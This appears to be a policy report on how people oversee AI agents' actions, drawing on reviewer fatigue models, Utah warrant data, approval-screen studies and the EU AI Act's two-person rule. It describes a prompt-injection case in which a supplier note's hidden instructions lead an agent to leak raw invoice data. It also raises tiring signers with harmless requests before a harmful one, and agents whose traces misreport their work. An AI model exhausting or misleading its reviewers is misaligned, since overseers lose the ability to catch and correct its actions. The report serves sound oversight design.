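Here C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can review while still catching every bad action. Each request beyond C lowers the chance of catching a bad action by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20 per cent. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 60 per cent chance of catching a bad action at the 45th request and a 20 per cent chance from the 65th onwards.

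If too few actions go to the reviewer, the program approves dangerous ones by itself, but too many wear the reviewer out. Turan ran the model on 125 sample actions chosen to be difficult.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
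| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case the reviewer stops more dangerous actions when shown fewer requests. But Turan tested no human reviewers. He labelled the 125 actions himself, used fixed rules to score the clear cases and an AI model to score the ambiguous ones, and assumed the fatigue curve. The three "reviewers" whose disagreements he reports are AI models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict character. He acknowledges that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire, and says a study of real people should come next.

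In Anthropic's test, which is only roughly comparable, testers got worse as requests accumulated, as Turan assumes, but they started at 17 per cent instead of 100. If real reviewers are similar, cutting the number of requests can only bring them back to a fairly poor level, and most of the improvement has to come from making each request easier to judge.

The model also implies that an AI, or the person directing it, could tire the signers out with harmless requests before making a harmful one. A daily limit on requests would make this harder. Requests over the limit should wait until the next day, because approving them automatically would reward sending too many.

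### Letting software clear the routine requests

The industry's main answer is to have software approve routine actions and either stop the rest or pass them to the user. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has done the same for new users. Cursor's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, gives the familiar reason that people stop reading after enough repeated requests, and reports that only about 7 per cent of chats now interrupt the user.

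If software clears 380 of the ministry's 400 daily requests, each official needs only half an hour to review the remaining 20. Bad requests should also be easier to notice. If two of the 400 are bad and the software sends both to the officials, they make up one in ten of the requests the officials review, instead of one in 200.

Yan's experiment gives reason not to expect too much from this. In a second group, an AI model cleared eight of the 18 actions and left ten for the participants, including all seven excessive ones. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with eight in the group that saw everything, but their decisions were no better. They blocked 54 per cent of the excessive actions, while the other group blocked 60 per cent. The difference is small for groups of this size, and 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

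A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They blocked only 40 per cent of the excessive actions. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", so people mostly postponed the decision and then approved the action when asked.

The software may be better at catching bad actions than the people it replaces. In Anthropic's test, it blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent). The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, but would have caught about 16 if the two had made their mistakes independently. Software and tester together would have stopped 943 commands, so the human added very little as a second checker.

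In its earlier account, Anthropic reported that the automated check did worse on a different test, missing 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Employees had refused some of those actions themselves, so here people had noticed things that the software did not. Anthropic has since improved the check but still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally.

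Software that decides which requests the signers see becomes a new single point of failure for the quorum. If it wrongly clears 17 per cent of bad requests, even perfect signers can stop at most 83 per cent, however many signers there are, because they never see the rest. The person who decides what counts as routine also gains much of the panel's power. For example, a president who could reclassify a communications shutdown as network maintenance would not need to persuade three officials to approve it.

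Some actions, such as cutting off a district's phones, should therefore go to the signers whatever the software concludes. Changes to the sorting rules should need the panel's approval too. The officials could also read a random sample of the requests the software has cleared. Reading twenty a day would take half an hour, and if 1 per cent of the cleared requests were bad, the officials would have about a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad request in a five-day week.

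Zhong and colleagues propose a way to ask for approval less often that relies less on judging risk. Their software holds an agent's file changes in a temporary copy and shows the user the combined result at the end, to keep or discard. The user makes one decision about known effects instead of guessing the effects of hundreds of commands. The software still asks right away about actions that cannot wait for a final review, such as reading a secret key. A phone shutdown cannot be held in a temporary copy either, because the harm begins when the phones go off.

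### A panel that meets rarely

The five harbour officials might receive only one request a month, so the figure for fresh testers is more relevant to them, though a minister may well have been approving other things all day. If each official approved a bad order 83 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a three-of-five quorum would let it through 96 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimous approval from a three-person panel would reduce that to 57 per cent.

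Officials would probably do better than those numbers indicate. The testers were working on something else when the request interrupted them, and refusing would have slowed their own task. An official who has set aside an hour for a single order, with lawyers to consult and a career at stake, is more like a developer reading a plan. Neither the tests nor the surveys had several people review the same request, so they don't show whether colleagues make each other more or less careful.

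Signers who rarely see requests get too little practice. The developers know what an ordinary request looks like, but an official who sees one order a month may not recognise an odd one and will have partly forgotten how the screen works. Citi's $81 trillion credit also went through a screen that staff seldom used. Practice requests would help if they are too few to become routine.

Requests to a panel can also become frequent without anybody deciding they should. If the AI asked for separate approval of each of the 140 masts and two exchanges, the officials would have about 25 seconds for each before the one-hour deadline. After a few orders like that, somebody would suggest an "always allow" setting for masts.

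## Who writes the briefing: warrant judges and reviewers of AI agents

A panel that gets one request a month can spend an hour on it and still know only what it contains. In the harbour example, the AI that proposes to cut off the phones also writes the account the five officials read.

American judges who review search warrants are in a similar position. Before searching a home, police generally have to convince a judge that they have probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a crime took place and that the search will turn up evidence of it. An officer sets out these grounds in an affidavit, a sworn written statement. The resident almost never knows about the application, so nobody disputes the officer's account. In a survey from the 1970s, some judges said that the police know the facts best and that judges should therefore generally issue the warrant.

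### Three minutes per warrant

de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, studied 33,465 applications that officers made through Utah's electronic warrant system between March 2017 and January 2020. The system records, to the second, when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides.

The officer starts from a template with standard wording and adds the facts, the place to search and an account of his own training and experience (the "hero statement"). The system alerts the judge on call, who reads the application on a screen. A judge who refuses has to give a reason, but one who approves only has to submit a warrant that the software has mostly filled in.

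Judges approved 93 per cent of warrant applications at the first attempt and 98 per cent eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. The median review took just over three minutes. According to UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026), judges approved more than 3,000 applications in less than a minute each.

Refusals took a median of nearly seven minutes, more than twice as long as approvals. In principle they should be quicker, because a judge can reject an application over one missing element but must check every element to approve it. The researchers see the longer time as a sign that judges expect to approve. Having to write a reason may also account for some of the difference.

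The median approved affidavit was 979 words long, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read. Judges probably read legal documents faster, but they gave many approvals too quickly for even someone reading 650 words a minute to have finished. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

### Were the applications simply good?

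Judges and academics who saw early results suggested several innocent explanations for the quick approvals. Applications to test a suspected drunk driver's blood are short and similar. Officers sometimes file near-copies for several suspects in one case, and a judge rereading a corrected application may need to look only at the correction. Accounting for any of these explanations doesn't change the median approval time much.

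| Approvals counted | Median review time |
|---|---|
| All | 2 min 50 s |
| Without drink-driving cases | 3 min 11 s |
| Without near-copies of other applications | 2 min 38 s |
| First submissions only | 2 min 53 s |

Judges can also skip the standard wording and read only the facts, which had a median length of 465 words. Counting only those words reduces the number of impossibly fast approvals, but many remain.

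The researchers' argument about affidavit length is weaker. They found almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and its review time. But review time includes all the time the application is open, even if the judge has stepped away, and the longest approval in this part of the data lasted 43 hours. A few cases like that can hide a difference of a minute or two. When the researchers controlled for the type of crime, the district and the judge's background, an extra 600 words was associated with about an extra minute of review, so judges do seem to spend longer on longer affidavits.

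The hardest explanation to rule out is that most applications deserved approval, since officers gain little by filing ones a judge will refuse. Nobody knows how many of the 33,465 applications did not deserve approval, and the researchers could not obtain the text of the ones judges refused.

The researchers did find other signs of trouble. Some judges approved almost every application while colleagues in the same district approved fewer than 80 per cent, even though judges who share a rota should receive similar applications over time. Several police officers said they had held back an application until a more favourable judge was on duty. In a random sample of approved warrants, the researchers found some that were unconstitutionally vague, some that relied on uncorroborated evidence and some with important errors in the affidavit. These examples show that judges approved some bad applications,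 but not how often this happened.

Utah's judiciary disputes the study. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said it had pointed out inaccurate data and problems with the methods almost a year before publication. It also said its own data show that judges average about 12 minutes per warrant.

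Reviews can average 12 minutes even when the median is three. If nine reviews take three minutes each and a tenth takes 93, the average is 12 minutes, but nine of the ten searches still go ahead after a three-minute review. The study's average is about nine minutes without 17 extreme cases and 23 minutes with them. The statement does not specify the inaccuracies, so it is hard to judge how much they matter.

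Judges were quick before electronic warrants too. Observers in a 1985 study, cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues, watched 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median length of two minutes and 12 seconds. But officers once had to answer any questions the judge had, and, according to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, the time and energy this took discouraged them from making weak applications. If so, electronic warrants may have changed which applications judges receive more than how long they spend reading them, much as batch signing changed which claims Cigna denied.

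### Lies that a careful reader would miss

In March 2020 police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot Breonna Taylor dead in her home during a search. They had a "no-knock" warrant, which let them enter without announcing themselves. The judge had reportedly signed five such warrants in 12 minutes.

To get a no-knock warrant, police must show evidence of danger or that evidence is likely to be destroyed. The affidavit gave little or no evidence that Taylor or her boyfriend was dangerous or likely to destroy evidence, and a judge could have noticed that gap by reading closely. But according to de Figueiredo and colleagues, investigations later showed that officers had also lied under oath to get the warrant. Five judges could each have spent an hour on the affidavit and still believed those lies.

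The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported a proposal to make Utah's judges explain in writing why they approve a warrant. This would make approving as much work as refusing. A judge who had to explain why Taylor was dangerous might have noticed that the affidavit gave no reason. The requirement would help less with false statements in an affidavit, because a judge can write a sensible explanation based on them.

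The law relies on honesty beforehand and challenges afterwards. American lawyers who address a judge without the other side present have a duty of candour, which requires them to disclose important facts, even those that hurt their case. But police officers write these affidavits, and in parts of Utah prosecutors check only some of them.

A defendant can challenge a false affidavit under the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in Franks v. Delaware. He has to show that the officer lied or recklessly disregarded the truth, and that the rest of the affidavit would not have justified the search. If he succeeds, the court excludes the evidence. But he needs substantial proof even to get a hearing, and someone the police search but never charge has no trial at which to object.

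Challenges to searches rarely succeed. In a 1983 study of 7,500 cases that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, defendants asked courts to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and won in 0.69 per cent of cases. Those figures cover every kind of objection, so successful challenges to false statements must be even rarer. Judges also seldom learn whether the searches they approved found anything, so they lack the feedback that kept participants working in the Berlin experiments.

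AI can also draft these accounts, and some American police forces use software that writes reports from body camera audio. An officer who signs a draft is reviewing a machine's account, and a judge who relies on it is the second reviewer. Both may miss something the software left out, as people did when they inspected circuit boards that a robot had already checked. Investigators can later compare the draft with the recording, but the recording also omits anything nobody said aloud.

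### Steering without a false sentence

A briefing can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the harbour officials receive this summary:

> An armed group that killed 30 people last month is planning another attack from the harbour district. It could come at any time. Cutting communications tonight would stop the group from coordinating by phone. The shutdown would affect only 4 per cent of the capital's residents and would end after twelve hours.

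Someone who opposed the order could write this one from the same facts:

> The order would cut off 60,000 people for twelve hours. It would silence a radio band that ambulances use and an exchange carrying election results. The evidence is three intercepted calls, none of which mentions a date. Police know which eleven phones the group uses and could block those instead.

The summaries differ most in which facts they include. The first leaves out the ambulances and the election, and the second leaves out the 30 deaths. The order of the facts also matters. An official who reads about the deaths first will tend to see the shutdown as a response to them, while one who first reads about the 60,000 people may see the intercepted calls as an excuse.

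The two summaries also frame the same facts differently. In a capital of 1.5 million people, "4 per cent" and "60,000" are the same number of people. "It could come at any time" and "none of which mentions a date" describe the same gap in the intelligence. The first summary omits the option of blocking eleven phones, so the choice seems to be between a shutdown and an attack. The second mentions this option but not that the group could buy new phones within an hour.

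An official who checked every sentence of the first summary would find no mistake. A duty of candour would require its author to mention the ambulances and the election, but would do little about the order or the wording. The author could also mislead readers unintentionally, since an AI that has spent the day looking for ways to stop an attack will have plenty to report about the attack and perhaps nothing about the election.

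### Four approval screens

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how the on-screen description of a request affects whether people approve it. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media to review an AI agent's requests. Each person made 12 decisions, for 960 in all, and half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

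In the researchers' main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The file name looks ordinary and the user has approved the recipient, so only someone who knows how the agent made the report can see the problem.

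Each volunteer used one of four screens. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth rearranged the same facts and added a statement of consequences just above the decision buttons. In the invoice example, volunteers read there that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and they had to decide for themselves whether that broke the restriction.

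| Screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16 s |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23 s |
| With restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 39 s |
| With statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The third screen added the restriction and the log together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one helped. Reminding people what the user had forbidden may have helped as much as showing them the history. Quoting the emergency law's conditions in the harbour request would be a similar reminder, and is easier than compiling a history.

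The evidence for the statement of consequences is much less certain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, the researchers estimated that the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the statement may have had no effect. Only 20 people used each screen, and the researchers do not describe the assignment as random. They call their analysis exploratory and did not register it in advance.

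Even so, if signers approved bad requests at these rates and erred independently, a panel requiring three approvals from five signers would let through 59 per cent of them with the short description on the first screen and about 10 per cent with the last screen.

The more informative screens also led people to refuse more good requests. Suppose ten requests in every thousand are bad and the same rates apply. Moving from the first screen to the last would stop about three more bad requests but block about 58 more good ones. That could be a sensible tradeoff for preventing a wrongful shutdown but a poor one for routine office work. The real rates would probably differ when so few requests are bad.

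### When the statement of consequences is wrong

The statements in the experiment were all correct. In the system that Hossain and colleagues propose, a monitoring program would write them from a record of what the agent did, without using the agent's own description. The program traces which files the agent used to make others, and it flags missing evidence.

The researchers tested this program separately, without human reviewers. Out of 120 violations, it detected 107, missed seven and reported that it had too little evidence to judge the other six. When the record was incomplete, it caught 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when the record was complete. If every signer relies on its statement, they all make the same error when it misses a violation.

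Even a correct statement of consequences may be too short. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 bad requests when shown the log and the same share when shown the statement. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing the chain itself in such cases. They also say a necessary next experiment is to show people deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries and measure how many they catch.

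*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Magentic-UI shows its user a trace, a record of its plan and actions with explanations and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. Six times, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it instead, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, according to the trace. The participant believed this, but the cart contained two.

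In the second study, the researchers wrote summaries of finished tasks by hand and asked people whether the agent's answers were correct. The summaries came in three designs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests. If the trace contained a false claim that the agent had met a requirement, so did the summary.

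People recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the list. Each design came with different questions, which may explain some of the differences. Many participants who accepted a wrong answer said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and others said they trusted an answer because they could see supporting evidence. One pointed out that readers who follow an agent's citations see only the sources the agent used and miss what other sources would have told them.

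Participants liked the list of assumptions because it showed them choices the agent had made without asking. A harbour briefing could include such a list. An entry such as "The AI assumed that no essential service uses exchange 2" would give the telecoms regulator something specific to check.

The third study tested a new display built around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster, a moderately large effect, but their accuracy hardly changed (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but the rise in confidence is a concern for a panel, because an official who is sure that an order is safe may talk a doubtful colleague into signing.

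### Asking somebody else to write it

One remedy is to have someone other than the requester write the briefing. A separate office could prepare the harbour briefing from the AI's detailed instruction, the network records and the original intercepts. Its staff should read that evidence before the AI's draft, or they will probably keep the draft's choice and arrangement of facts. They should also be independent of the president, or they may want the order approved as much as he does.

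A separate author can still miss facts that aren't in the records. The monitoring program that Hossain and colleagues built can trace a file because it monitors every step in the file's creation, but no network record would include the electoral commission's schedule for counting votes. So the separate office needs the time and authority to call people outside the government's security services.

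### Links to the record

Linking each claim to its source makes a briefing easier to check, but whoever writes the briefing chooses both the claims and the links. In the second Magentic-UI study, people with linked text still accepted almost half of the wrong answers.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that also looks for omissions when lawyers use AI to summarise depositions (transcripts of sworn testimony taken before a trial). An AI model extracts a list of facts from the transcript, each with a page and line number. The program then compares two summaries and marks whether each fact appears in both, only one or neither.

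The program also checks citations. In one example, a summary describes a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The cited testimony supports the amount but does not mention life insurance, so the program marks the citation as insufficient.

For the harbour order, a list of facts missing from both summaries could be the most useful part, because ordinary links lead only to evidence that an author chose to include. The list could show that neither summary mentions a hospital inside the district. But an AI compiles the list and can also omit facts. Farzi and colleagues have not tested whether lawyers catch more errors with their prototype.

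### An opposing brief

Judges in most criminal disputes hear from two informed sides, but a warrant judge hears from only one, as would the harbour officials. To supply the other side, the government could assign a lawyer to write the best case for refusing each order. The lawyer would receive the order and the evidence when the officials do, and would write something like the second summary.

An opponent can correct the briefing's selection of facts and its framing, and supply the alternatives it leaves out. Because their job is to find objections, they also have a reason to phone the electoral commission, whereas an official who assumes the order is sound may see no need to.

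The main drawback is that a lawyer who has to oppose everything will also raise weak objections to good orders, and officials may learn to ignore the lawyer's objections. Letting the lawyer report that there is no serious objection would help. The lawyer also takes up some of the officials' hour and is one more person who knows a secret. Both seem acceptable for a district-wide shutdown, but not for repairs to a single mast.

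An AI could write the opposing brief within minutes. But if the same model writes both briefs from the same database, it may leave the vote count out of both, and officials who see two documents that appear to disagree could wrongly believe that someone has examined every important point. The second AI should at least be a different model with access to different sources. Officials could still side with whichever brief is better argued, so it would help to list the facts on which the briefs agree and those on which they differ.

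### Different briefings for different signers

The officials could also receive briefings from different authors. The defence ministry might brief one official, the emergency services another and a court-appointed lawyer a third. One author's omission would then not mislead the whole panel.

This can backfire in a quorum. Suppose every official who knows about the vote count refuses the order, and every official who doesn't know approves it. The table shows how often a three-of-five panel approves the order, assuming that omissions are independent across the separate briefings.

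| Chance that a briefing omits the vote count | One shared briefing | Five briefings, no discussion | Five briefings, facts shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 17% |

Separate briefings help even when the officials never talk, as long as most authors would find the vote count. If most would miss it, separate briefings without discussion are worse than a shared one, because the one or two officials who know about the count cannot stop the other three. Sharing facts helps in both cases, because one informed official can then warn the others.

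To guard against loafing, the officials could exchange these facts only after each has recorded a first judgment, and then hold the final vote.

Five authors who all draw on the AI's database would make many of the same omissions, so the real benefit would be smaller than in the table. Five full briefings would also be expensive. Two authors with different sources, such as the security services and the electoral commission, would probably omit less between them than five authors working from the same files.

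## The EU AI Act's rule that two people must verify a match

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bars organisations from acting on certain identifications made by software, such as a face match, until at least two people have separately verified them. How much the second person adds depends largely on what "separately" means, and the Act does not define the word.

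### What overseers must be able to do

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Its high-risk class includes systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

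- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

This list, in paragraph 4, binds the provider, the company that develops the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has to choose overseers with the necessary skills. Paragraph 4 covers what overseers are able to do, so the provider may still have complied if an official could have overridden a bad recommendation but accepted it without reading it.

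### Two people for one kind of match

Paragraph 5 adds the two-person rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active participation by comparing a face, voice or way of walking with a database. The rule does not cover software that only confirms a person's claimed identity, which the Act's preamble, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, treats as verification. A sensor at a door that people use knowingly is also not "remote", according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

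For remote systems, the deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. If either does nothing, the deployer may not act on the match. This is a safer default than the Patriot system's automatic mode, in which the system fires if the operator does nothing.

The paragraph does not specify what happens when one of the two people refuses to confirm a match. It requires two confirmations but sets no limit on how many people the deployer may ask. Suppose each officer has a 30 per cent chance of confirming a false match, independently of the others. Two officers would both confirm it 9 per cent of the time. If the police could bring in a third officer whenever the first two disagreed, the false match would go through 22 per cent of the time. A deployer can avoid this by treating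 any refusal as final.

The two-person rule also has a large exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force cannot exempt itself, because the exception depends on a law, and an exempt force must still meet the rest of Article 14. But in these fields a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The need for speed is a reasonable argument for an exception when officers are looking for someone in a moving crowd, but a much weaker one when detectives are studying last week's recording.

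### A rule that starts in December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for biometrics and other stand-alone systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Commission's consolidated text shows no change to the wording of Article 14. Some systems already in use will have longer to comply, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) extends to December 2030.

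Official guidance does not yet explain what "separately" means. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission has promised later guidelines on how to meet the requirements. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the drafts treat human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, so a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer.

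Technical standards may settle the question in practice. Once the EU publishes a harmonised standard, authorities presume that providers who follow it meet the matching legal requirement. In May 2026, drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management were open for public comment, and the standards bodies were still preparing most of the others (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). The work was still under way in late November, when the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters here because a committee drafting a standard could decide how independent the two checks have to be.

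*Recital 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, part of the Act's preamble, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. It allows both people to come from the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system. It also says the rule should not cause "unnecessary burden or delays", and that it "could be sufficient" for the system's logs to record the separate verifications automatically. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

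### One face match, checked two ways

Suppose somebody robs a shop in a railway station, and the police compare a picture from the station's camera with a database of two million photographs. Their country has not used the exception, and they have met the Act's other conditions for such a search. The software returns a photograph of a plumber named Jonas, with a similarity score of 94 out of 100. Jonas is innocent, and the robber is not in the database.

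Large searches produce mistakes like this even with good software. If the software wrongly matches only one pair of strangers in a million, two million comparisons will produce two false matches on average. The people it wrongly picks out will also tend to look like the robber, which makes them harder for the officers to rule out than strangers chosen at random.

In the first arrangement, officers Weber and Novak use the same case page, which shows the two pictures, the score, and each officer's answer as soon as it is entered. Weber studies the pictures for 20 seconds and confirms the match. Novak sees the score and Weber's answer, looks briefly at the pictures, and also confirms the match. The police arrest Jonas.

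In the second arrangement, each officer sees the two pictures on their own screen, without the score or the other officer's answer. Each has to record a decision and the features that support it. Weber confirms the match again. Novak notices that the ears are a different shape and refuses to confirm it. The software then shows the score and both answers, and the police leave Jonas alone.

Novak will not always notice the ears. Suppose that each officer, working alone, has a 30 per cent chance of confirming this match, and that Novak agrees 80 per cent of the time after seeing Weber confirm it. If Weber answers first, both officers confirm the match 24 per cent of the time in the first arrangement and 9 per cent in the second. The 9 per cent figure is optimistic, because a strong resemblance can fool both officers. The 24 per cent figure depends on a guess about how often Novak would follow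 Weber, though experiments have found that people often check less when they can see a reliable colleague's answer.

### Do both arrangements comply?

The second arrangement should comply on any reasonable reading if both officers have the training and authority the Act requires. Hiding the score at first should not conflict with the duty to let overseers interpret the output, because they see the score before anyone acts.

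The first arrangement is harder to judge. In its favour, two people looked at the pictures, each confirmed the match, and the log recorded both confirmations. Article 14 does not require anyone to hide a score or a colleague's answer, and the recital's warning about burdens suggests lawmakers wanted a light procedure.

On the other hand, "at least two natural persons" already requires two people, so "separately" should mean something more. The same article lists automation bias as a danger, and a large score beside the pictures makes it more likely. Novak may also have confirmed Weber's opinion more than the identification.

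A regulator would probably accept the first arrangement because of the recital. A court could still adopt the stricter reading, which fits the rule's purpose better because a second person who goes along with the first does little to prevent an incorrect match. Even on the lenient reading, Novak's approval might not count if she hardly looked at the pictures, because the article requires her to verify the match as well as confirm it.

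That would be difficult to prove from a basic log. If Novak had confirmed the match in both arrangements, each log would contain two names, two times and two confirmations. To tell the arrangements apart, the log would also have to record what each officer could see before answering.

The software provider may decide which reading applies before the police do. Paragraph 5 relies on measures that the provider either builds into the system or identifies for the deployer to carry out. A provider that sells only the shared case page has in effect chosen the lenient reading for its customers, unless they insist on something better.

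### Can people do what the law expects?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that laws like this rely on abilities people mostly lack. He surveyed 41 policy documents, including 23 passed or proposed laws, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and found that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies assign them.

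His second criticism, which follows from the first, is that requiring human oversight can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to junior staff. In the station case, a police chief could defend unreliable software by saying that two officers check every match, then blame Weber and Novak after a wrongful arrest.

Green opposes letting government algorithms run alone. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. For face matching, the police would first have to show that pairs of officers catch false matches.

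Some of Green's main examples are predictions, such as a score that helps a judge decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The judge cannot check whether the prediction is right when making the decision. Weber and Novak can compare the two pictures, so Green's pessimism may apply less strongly to them. Lookalikes could still fool a careful pair, which is a reason to test them.

Laux and Ruschemeier make a narrower criticism of Article 14, which is, to their knowledge, the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They object that it requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, although the bias arises among the deployer's staff and has causes that providers do not control. If the police give Novak 200 matches to check in a shift, a warning in the software will not give her more time. Awareness may achieve little by itself, since training about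 the bias only partly helped Skitka's students.

They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, partly because nobody may know what the right decision would have been without the bias. The right answer is easier to establish for a face match, because fingerprints or an alibi may later clear Jonas. But confirming a wrong match would not prove automation bias, since both officers might have looked carefully and been fooled by the resemblance.

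Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that harmonised standards should refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. Such a standard could call for providers to hide the first officer's answer from the second, and the Act would not need to change.

Authorities would still need a way to check compliance. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. Both station arrangements would pass a checklist that covered only the number of people, their training and the log. An experiment could measure the unsafe approval rate directly by mixing 100 known false matches with genuine ones and counting how many of the false ones get two confirmations in each arrangement.

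### What Jonas gains from the rule

Even if the officers are poor at spotting false matches, the rule requires the police to give the task to two people with the right training, rather than to whoever is at the desk. The word "authority" presumably means that Novak can refuse a match without asking her superior. That gives her some support if her superior wants an arrest, though Article 14 sets out no protection for her afterwards.

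If the log identifies the officers, investigators know whom to question. Records can also show a pattern that isn't visible in any single case, as the review times of Utah's judges did.

Jonas could also complain of a specific breach if only one officer had checked the match, or if Novak had never received the training. Proving either would be much easier than proving that Novak trusted a score too much. Jonas would first have to find out that the police had used the software, and then obtain the log. National law could affect whether a court would exclude the evidence or award him compensation.

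The rule offers him much less if two trained officers looked carefully and were both wrong. Recording their names could even make Green's scapegoating problem worse. The log should therefore show the conditions their employer set, including how many matches they had to check that day and how long they had for each.

### Military AI

The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to its article on scope, which is in the archive of AI laws kept by ETO, a Georgetown University research project. An army that used face matching to choose whom to attack would therefore not have to follow the two-person rule, even though a wrong match would have worse consequences than an arrest.

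Some military rules resemble parts of the EU rule. The closest is the independent verification that the Israeli army says it requires, but a single analyst working independently of the software could meet that requirement. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require two people to verify a target, and the two-person rule for American nuclear launch crews covers only whether the order is authentic.

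The harbour order would fall outside paragraph 5 even if a civilian ministry ran the AI, because cutting off a district's phones does not identify anybody. A government that copied the rule for such orders would need to say whether an official may see a colleague's answer before giving his own, and whether one refusal is final or the president may keep asking until he has enough approvals.

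## Designing a sign-off that depends on understanding

A government that copied the EU's two-person rule for its own AI could test its signers by sending them bad requests and counting how many they approve. Airports already test baggage screeners this way.

### Planted requests

Security screeners almost never see a real bomb, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1 per cent of bags contained a target as when 50 per cent did. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets look at fewer of the objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there.

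Many airports add fake weapons to X-ray images, a method called threat image projection. This makes targets more common and gives screeners regular feedback on whether they spotted the fake weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain that, under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. At the airport they studied, screeners found 88 per cent of the fake weapons.

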